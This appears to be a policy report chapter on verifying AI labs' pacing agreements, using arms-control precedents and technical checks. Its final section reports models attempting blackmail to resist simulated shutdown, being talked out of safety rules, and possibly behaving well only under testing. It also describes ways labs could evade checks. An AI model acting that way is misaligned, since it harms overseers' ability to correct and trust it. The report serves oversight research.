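The signers of a pacing agreement will hold back only if each can tell that the others are doing so, however long their lead. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had the same problem with weapons that could have destroyed both countries. Starting in 1988, they sent inspectors into each other's missile bases and factories. Their last inspection rules were in the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, which took effect in February 2011. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers.

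### Six steps from declaration to dispute

Inspectors can't search a whole country, so a verification regime starts by making each side describe what it has. New START had six elements, most of which also appear in other treaties with inspections:

1. **Baseline declaration.** Each side listed its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, with a unique identifying number for every missile and bomber.
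2. **Data exchange.** Each side updated its list every six months.
3. **Notification.** Between updates, it reported most changes within five days. It also gave at least 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other side could watch by satellite.
4. **Short-notice inspection.** Inspectors compared part of the list with what was actually there.
5. **Managed access.** The host could shield unrelated secrets, provided that inspectors could still confirm the fact they had come to check.
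6. **A commission.** Officials from both sides met in private to settle disputes about compliance and about what the rules meant.

A declaration helps to expose cheating because it commits a government to details. If inspectors find a missile whose identification number is missing from the declaration, they have evidence of a breach without counting every other missile in the country. A government that lies must also keep its declarations and notifications consistent with each other and with satellite pictures for years.

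The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, where evidence might have settled the matter.

### One inspection, from notice to report

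New START let each side make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other places, such as storage depots and test ranges. An earlier treaty had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that under New START, inspectors could do in one base visit work that had previously taken two.

The United States had to give Russia at least 32 hours' notice before an inspection team landed, but it did not have to name the Russian missile base the team would visit. Up to ten inspectors flew to one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examined their equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. The base then had an hour to stop moving anything large enough to be or hide a missile, and Russia had 24 hours to get the team there.

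The team leader chose one missile to examine only after the hosts had stated how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The Russians could cover the warheads so that the team could count them without seeing their design, but they had to let the inspectors look at the covers first. The team could also read the numbers on spare missiles and look inside one launcher that Russia had declared empty. The inspectors spoke only to their escorts. They could not take photographs, but they could ask the hosts to photograph anything that remained in doubt.

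Both sides then signed a report in English and Russian. The inspectors could record anything they found ambiguous, and the hosts could add an explanation. Either government could take an unresolved question to the commission. Even after leaving the job, the inspectors could not publish what they had learned unless both governments agreed.

Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the host did not know in advance which one they would choose. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one. If only one in fifty did, the chance would be 18 percent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose large-scale cheating than small breaches. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate that he expected the inspections to deter cheating because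 each side would know that the other could uncover discrepancies (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*).

### How New START lost its inspectors

By 1 February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START, sent 25,449 notifications, exchanged 42 sets of data and held 19 commission meetings, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The inspections had all taken place by 2020, when the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* gave the same total. The two governments then sent each other about 5,600 more notifications without any inspections to check them.

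The United States and Russia had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia used a clause on temporary exemptions to exempt all its facilities from inspection at once. It argued that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States denied this and said the clause covered specific problems at specific facilities. In November, Russia called off a meeting of their joint commission, the obvious place to settle the dispute. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, calls the commission "all-important" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, but it can do nothing if either country stays away.

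A lab could use a similar clause to turn evaluators away during a security incident or a product launch. An agreement between labs should therefore limit each exemption to one site and a few days, and send disputes to someone who can decide them even if one lab refuses to attend.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, blaming American hostility over Ukraine and elsewhere. The United States stopped sharing data in March and notifications in June, calling these steps reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back. Russia did not return, but it seems to have kept roughly to the treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an American finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The evidence came from satellites and other intelligence rather than inspectors. Countries can evidently keep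 roughly to agreed limits for a while after inspections stop, perhaps because, in this case, both governments had planned their forces around those limits.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). President Trump wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted to address China's growing arsenal too. Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Six months later the two countries were holding no talks on the subject (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

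On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

### Successes and failures under other treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is probably the clearest success. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The complete ban made checking easier, because after that date even one banned missile was a breach. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch on the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray what came out because the factory made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one.

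These inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it did not suspend its own obligations until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. A lab that had publicised joining a safety agreement might be just as reluctant to announce that the agreement was failing.

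Inspectors who look only where the host tells them to can miss a secret weapons programme, as happened in Iraq. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered most of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

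The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement for states. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared nuclear facilities, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of secret work. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets. For AI labs, the equivalent of Tuwaitha would be an evaluator checking every declared training run while a team at the lab trains another model on undeclared computers.

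The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

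Negotiators later spent years on a plan for inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that visits would put defence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets at risk without reliably detecting cheating.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting companies. Its inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, most of them private businesses with trade secrets to protect. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, but rules on managed access let it cover equipment and log off computers. No member has demanded a challenge inspection, despite strong evidence that Syria kept and used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

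The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but it stops being convincing if nobody requests an inspection for decades. A country that requests one risks exposing its sources, looking foolish if inspectors find nothing and being challenged in return. A lab would have the same worries about accusing a rival. Labs could avoid this by agreeing on a number of surprise inspections each year, as the United States and Russia did under New START, so that an inspection implies no accusation.

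### Why stronger inspection can prevent a deal

The American objection to biological inspections is an example of a wider problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that for a deal between rivals to work, inspections must reveal enough to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a dangerous advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, so the rivals keep arming even though both would be better off if they stopped.

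In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. A deal without inspectors, in which the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites, is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The watching state can reward compliance with S, the amount the two sides together save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race. In each period, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off the cheat is after success than after being caught and punished, and δ is the discount factor, as before. If S is 10, G is 60, λ is 0.1, k is 0.5 and δ is 0.99, the watching state must detect about half of all attempts.

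If spies and satellites cannot achieve that, inspectors can raise τ. But inspectors may also recruit informants or learn how to attack the base they are visiting. The inspected state then expects to do worse in a conflict, and the inspecting state may be tempted to start one.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases that cover almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991, even when it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The most successful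 limits of the period covered large warships, which each side's spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could watch from outside.

The theory explains these cases well, but other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. The model also assumes that an innocent state never sets off an alarm. False alarms happen, so agreements may be even harder to sustain than the model predicts.

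Labs could face the same trade-off. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab gets 6 if both labs hold back, 2 if both race and 8 if it cheats without being caught. We can suppose that a lab caught cheating loses 4. The figures below are invented, but they show how managed access could save a deal.

| What evaluators see | Breaches caught | Cost to each lab of leaked secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
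| Everything | 80 percent | 5 | Restraint is worth only 1, so the labs prefer to race |
| Summaries written by the lab | 20 percent | 0 | Cheating is worth 7.2, so it pays |
| Original records, with unrelated secrets hidden | 60 percent | 2 | Restraint is worth 4 and cheating 3.6, so a deal is possible |

### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

In 2025 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments guard advanced AI chips much as they guard the material for nuclear weapons. The same year, the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that nuclear non-proliferation was the wrong framework, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single kind of weapon. Both arguments concern governments, but Horowitz and Kahn's objection also applies to labs.

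*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely each is used in the armed forces and the economy.

| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: many ways to verify a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with limited inspection |
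| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: deals with intensive inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no deals |

Inspectors at an AI lab would need to tell work that the agreement permits from work that it forbids. This would be hard under a limit on automated AI research, because the same models, chips and staff do both kinds of work, and an inspector who examined it closely would learn the lab's most valuable methods. A promise to run an agreed test avoids this problem, since an evaluator need not learn how the lab built the model. The comparison with arms control therefore holds better for some duties than for others.

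Labs also have nothing like a missile for inspectors to count. Building another missile takes factories and months of work, but an employee can copy a model in minutes. Counting copies would be pointless anyway, because a lab needs only one hidden model to speed up its research. Inspectors would have to count something physical, such as chips, or follow a process, such as a training run, from start to finish.

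New START forbade each superpower to obstruct the other's spy satellites. AI labs have no such satellites. A lab can buy commercial pictures of a rival's data centre, but the pictures do not show what the chips inside are doing. Spying on the rival's computers would be a crime. Labs therefore depend more on inspectors than the superpowers did, although the trade-off between transparency and security is hardest to manage during inspections.

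One substitute for on-site inspection is to make more activity visible from outside. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for nuclear weapons in which states would help each other count their launchers by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. Labs could similarly allow their suppliers' records to be used to check their declarations, since several labs buy chips from Nvidia and rent computers from the same few cloud companies. But some suppliers have interests of their own. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic, has invested in it, and competes with it.

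A leaked trade secret cannot expose a lab to military attack, as a leaked military secret can expose a country, and the lab can sue whoever was responsible. But a rival can use a leaked training method the next day, whereas a government may never fight the war in which a military secret would matter. Lawsuits are also an uncertain remedy. A judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI, for example.

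Labs already lose some secrets whenever researchers change employers, so inspection could do less extra harm, since a rival may soon learn a method anyway. But an evaluator who has seen inside three labs would be a very attractive recruit for a fourth. The agreement should bind evaluators to secrecy for life, as New START did, and bar them from working for any frontier lab for a year or two.

Staff who leave can also expose a hidden programme, as Pasechnik did. A lab's secret training run would probably need dozens of people, and some of them will have friends at rival firms. Labs could encourage such disclosures by agreeing that confidentiality contracts don't stop employees from speaking to the inspectors. Inspectors would still need to check a former employee's claims against records, because someone who leaves on bad terms may exaggerate.

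In a 2026 book, Jane Vaynman finds that political upheaval at home can make adversaries more willing to reach an agreement. Those that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Altman, Amodei and Musk belong in the second group, so a lightly monitored agreement on the pace of AI development is unlikely to satisfy them.

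### Detecting a breach in time

No inspection system catches everything. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. American officials were still using a version of this standard in January 2023. They found Russia in breach for refusing inspections but judged that any earlier excess of warheads had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

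The IAEA quantifies this standard. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month. It allows three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel, because a state would need longer to make a weapon from it.

An agreement between labs needs similar numbers for how large a breach must be to matter and how soon the others must know about it. Suppose the signers have agreed to work at half speed, and each can tolerate a rival secretly gaining two months' worth of work. A lab that cheats by working at full speed gains half a month's work every month, so it reaches that limit in four months. If the others need one month to confirm the breach and another to get back to full speed, inspectors have two months to find it. With one inspection a month, each inspection needs a 68 percent chance of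 finding the breach for the overall chance to be 90 percent.

The result of this calculation is much worse if AI speeds up research. If cheating gained a lab two months' work every month, the lab would pass the limit in one month, before the others could confirm the breach and respond. Even with more frequent inspections, the labs would have to agree on faster ways to confirm a breach and respond to it, and they would need continuous evidence from people or instruments already inside each lab.

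## Technical checks on training and computing power

Instruments can measure computing power more easily than research, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for months and uses a lot of electricity. A lab can also use machines to prove some narrow facts to a rival without revealing its model or training data. For example, a check might confirm that a site did no training last week, or that a particular model produced a particular answer.

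### Counting chips and hours

Compute accounting starts from the chips a lab has declared and calculates the most that they could have trained:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt site can power 40,000 of its Rubin chips. Each performs up to 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a compact number format used in training. If a lab trains on all of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the total is

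40,000 × 17.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP

A 5 percent error in this figure is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the output of 2,000 of the chips over the 90 days. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the European Union presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The error could hide a training run 11 times that threshold. If a lab had ten such sites, errors of this size could together hide a run half as large as the one in the example.

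An auditor can easily misestimate a lab's training compute by 5 percent, for example by assuming 40 percent utilisation when the lab achieved 42. The number format matters even more, since the same chips' peak speed in BF16 is less than a quarter of their peak speed in a less precise format. The European Commission (2025) accepts companies' estimates of their training compute if they are accurate to within 30 percent. That may be good enough to tell whether a model is far above a threshold, but it is too loose for rivals who have agreed to limit their pace.

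Accounting with a 5 percent error is much better at enforcing a generous cap than a ban. In the previous section's example, the signers could tolerate a rival secretly gaining two months' worth of work. A lab that hid 5 percent of its computing power would need 40 months to gain that much. But if the labs had banned a dangerous kind of training, a single hidden run of 10^26 FLOP could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

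An auditor can check the total by a second route. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* compares estimates based on hardware with estimates based on the model itself. A common rule of thumb for the latter is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 3 trillion parameters trained on 120 trillion tokens would need about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which matches the example. The rule is less reliable for models with complex designs. Labs also treat their parameter and token counts as secrets, so they would have to give them to an auditor rather than to each other.

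### Sealed records and repeated training

An auditor can detect whether a lab has rewritten its records after a dispute begins by asking for a hash, or fingerprint, of each record when the lab creates it. If the lab later produces an altered version, the hashes will not match. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A matching hash proves that the record existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the record was true.

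Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined commitments with inspections in a plan for governments to monitor large training runs:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The lab keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the lab matches each snapshot to a transcript. Both sides handle hashes wherever possible, so the inspectors need not see the model.
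4. The two sides securely repeat parts of the training to confirm that the transcript really leads to the snapshot.
5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Random inspection can find a training run that accounting would miss. If 2,000 of the 40,000 chips did undeclared training and each kept a snapshot of it, inspectors who checked 59 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 2,000. The snapshots have to be frequent enough to record short runs, and the inspectors need a complete list of chips to choose from.

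Repeating the training takes more computing power. If the lab divides its 90-day run into 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 30 of them, the auditor has a 96 percent chance of exposing a false record that covers a tenth of the segments. But repeating those 30 segments on a neutral cluster of 1,000 chips would take 108 days. With 10,000 shorter segments, the same number of checks would take about 11 days, though the lab would have to store ten times as many versions of the model. Repeated calculations can also differ slightly, so the two sides must agree beforehand on how close a match has to be.

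Shavit presented the plan as a set of problems for researchers to solve. Many chips in use at the time lacked the security features the plan required, and it did not cover small training runs.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what inspectors would have to establish:

- The declared models and their outputs came from the work that the developer described.
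- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
- The developer has no hidden data centres.

A developer that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught, so even a very strong check on declared work is of little use if nobody looks for undeclared work. The report identifies six largely independent ways to gather evidence. Three are technical: security features in chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. If three independent checks each caught 60 percent of breaches, together they would catch about 94 percent.

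Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Rival labs are less formidable than states, which have intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation than the technical checks, but their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting undeclared work at a known data centre by putting a gateway on every cable that connects the site to the outside world. The gateway would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the lab kept the data. Later, the auditor could pick hashes at random, and the lab would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility that repeated the calculation.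 If the lab had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

The gateway suits rivals because both sides can watch the hashes leave, and neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. But it works only if someone guards the building against other connections, and it would mainly stop a lab from taking the results of undeclared work out of the building, not from doing the work. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which the labs could easily afford.

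### Recognising training by its power use

During training, large numbers of chips calculate together and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Power use is less steady when a model is answering customers, because the mix of requests keeps changing. A sensor clamped around a power cable can detect the difference without access to the lab's data.

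Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their method could use five seconds of readings to tell training from inference (the use of a finished model) and from other computing, with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

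In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected hidden training with 98 percent success using readings that chips already report about themselves. The method requires no new equipment, but a rival would have to trust data from the monitored lab's own machines. Detection fell to 43 percent for the hardest type of disguised training.

Both methods learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a system that uses recordings of a chip's supply current during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recordings, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

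The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, and Kimpson tested it on only one chip with a small model. At the same false-alarm rate, 40,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would have to monitor a small sample of chips or combine many readings before accusing anyone.

One meter for the whole site would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The false-alarm rate was 1 percent, or about three false alarms a day. With a full day's readings and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 days, they still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the strongest disguise they tested. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267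 percent more compute for the same result. A lab that needed this much extra compute to cheat would gain much less of a lead, even if nobody caught it.

These results need confirmation at a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger the alarm. A power meter also shows only that a site is training something. It could help verify a complete halt, but not Anthropic's November promise to postpone pretraining its next model, because the company can still train others. A lab could make such a promise easier to check by reserving some sites entirely for customers and letting an auditor meter them.

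### Proving what a chip ran and which model answered

Some AI chips can report what software they are running in a form that is hard to forge. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loaded and signs the hash with its key. An auditor then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. This process, called attestation, proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, if the manufacturer designed the chip well and kept its keys safe.

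Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, but Nvidia does not guarantee it against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a bigger problem when a lab owns its chips, because a lab that rents them cannot normally open the machines. Google also designs many of its own chips. If it used them to attest to its own conduct, OpenAI could check that conduct only by trusting Google as the manufacturer.

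A cryptographic proof can show which model wrote an answer without anyone having to trust the chip. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026). The lab first commits to a model's weights. FlashProve can then generate a proof, for any prompt and reply, that the committed model produced that reply. Someone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic suggests that this could help verify compliance with limits on pace.

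The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Generate proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
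| Send the proof of a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Total overhead per chip | About 72 times normal inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

This is a large improvement. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best methods of this kind as thousands of times slower than normal inference.

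An auditor could ask for proofs of only a few replies, chosen at random after the lab had sent them, since no lab would pay 72 times as much for every answer. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the cost of inference. If the lab had used a different model for one reply in a hundred, 300 proofs would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the switch.

FlashProve could make common tests much harder to cheat on. A lab might otherwise submit one version of its model to the evaluators and sell another. The evaluators could require proof that the model they tested was the one the lab had committed to, and then require the same proof for replies to customers. The proofs would not reveal a stronger model that the lab used only for its own research.

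OpenAI might hesitate to rely on a verification tool written by Anthropic, but the code is public and includes a second, slower proof checker written in the proof assistant Lean. A formal proof guarantees that this checker accepts only statements covered by the system's security theorem. The team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly, so the labs should pay for an independent audit before relying on the tool.

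### What labs could use now

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, in order to bill them. Two labs that rent from the same company could let it report their chip-hours to an auditor every month. The auditor would compare the figures with each lab's declaration and tell the other lab only whether they matched. A lab would need the cloud company's help to falsify the figures, and the company would risk losing other customers if it helped.

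A cloud provider knows how much computing power a lab rented, but not necessarily what the lab did with it. Each lab would also have to name all its suppliers, since one company cannot report on chips rented from another. The scheme would be unequal, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power and would be easy to check, while Google runs its own data centres and has no outside supplier to confirm its use. Because Google is both Anthropic's supplier and its rival, it should send its records of Anthropic's use straight to the auditor. The agreement should also require Google to admit meters or inspectors to its own sites.

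The table gives a rough estimate of how soon rival labs could use each check.

| Check | Readiness in December 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours confirmed by cloud companies | Usable now | Consent from labs and suppliers; another method for sites that labs own |
| Commitments to models and training records | Usable now | A list of the records that labs must seal |
| Attestation by existing chips | Usable now for simple claims | Better protection against physical attack |
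| Proofs of which model answered | Ready for a trial | An independent audit; tests on the labs' own models |
| Repeating segments of training | Ready for a trial | A neutral cluster; rules on how closely results must match |
| Power meters for whole sites | Ready for a trial | Tests in real data centres |
| Current sensors on individual chips | Needs new equipment | Tests on many chips and large models |
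| Gateways that hash all traffic | Needs new equipment | A working device; guards against other connections |
| Chips that save snapshots of their work | Needs new firmware and possibly new chips | Secure designs that manufacturers adopt |

A first agreement could easily combine the first two checks in the table. The cloud companies would confirm the total amount of computing a lab used, and the commitments would stop the lab from changing its account of how it used it. The labs could then try the next four checks on one declared model before relying on them. A trial would also show how often the checks wrongly flag honest labs, which matters as much as how often they catch cheats.

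### Better algorithms and unsafe models

Suppose two labs accept the same cap on compute and one of them soon releases a far better model. That lab may have found a better training method or used hidden chips, but its rival cannot tell which from the accounts, because the declared compute would be the same in both cases. An honest lab that makes a discovery could therefore face an accusation of cheating. It might clear its name by letting a neutral party repeat part of the training, but the neutral party would learn the new method unless the work took place in a secure facility.

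The definition of training compute can make this problem worse. The European Commission's definition excludes computing that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. A pacing agreement that copied this definition would exempt many of the experiments that speed up progress. The labs should count every chip-hour they use, including for research. Even then, the total would not measure how good the resulting ideas were.

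These checks also cannot show that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could verify that a lab had used less than a given amount of compute, or that its model had scored below a given level on a test, and the rule might still fail to prevent the danger. Proof that customers are getting the model that evaluators tested offers little reassurance if the test was poor. Judging whether the test was good enough, or whether a new training method is making models dangerous faster than expected, requires experts who can examine the research and question the researchers.

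## Outside evaluators shared by several labs

A lab would not let a rival's researchers read its plans, and it would hardly trust a rival's verdict on its safety. The experts who examine the labs therefore have to come from outside all of them. An outside evaluator can inspect a lab, protect its secrets and tell the other labs whether that lab is keeping its promises.

### What one outsider can replace

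If five labs inspected one another, each would have to admit inspectors from the four others, for 20 inspections in all. A shared evaluator would need only five inspections, and each lab would expose its secrets to one organisation instead of four competitors. The evaluator could also apply the same definitions to every lab.

The labs still have to trust the evaluator to report what it finds. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and the evaluator can find 60 percent of breaches. If the evaluator reports everything it finds, a clean report cuts the estimated chance of cheating to 15 percent. If it would keep quiet about half of what it finds, a clean report cuts the chance only to 23 percent. A lab that had to be 80 percent sure that its rival was complying would sign the agreement only in the first case, even though the inspections are equally thorough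 in both.

An evaluator therefore needs access, independence and the freedom to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adds expertise to these requirements, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong. For example, a model may behave well only because it is being trained or tested. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, also wants tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

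The access an evaluator needs depends on what it is checking. The Decoder reports that to investigate an accident, METR wants to run the models involved, read complete transcripts of what they did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. An evaluator needs far less access to check that a lab delayed a release.

A shared evaluator is also a tempting target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers in both cases obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated the incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator holding five labs' secrets would need defences at least as good as the labs' own.

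### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without an outside evaluator. Each lab ran its own safety tests, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab gave the other access through the interface that customers use, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

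OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against some attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions designed to provoke made-up facts, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic put OpenAI's models and its own in simulated situations where they could help with crimes, flatter a deluded user or resist being shut down. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than the Claude models to help with requests such as planning a terrorist attack. But o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models, and every model tested sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator.

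Both labs published results that reflected badly on their own models, which suggests that they ran the tests in good faith. A narrow safety arrangement can evidently survive a dispute about something else. The labs published these results after Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude at the start of August. Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking the terms of service but said that access for safety tests would continue.

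The exercise required little of either lab, though. The models were already on sale, and neither lab could see how the other trained its models or used them internally. Each lab also chose its own tests and knew its own models better than the other's, which makes the scores hard to compare.

Government testers have seen models earlier. The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In 2025 the US institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. An attacker could combine them with other tricks to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

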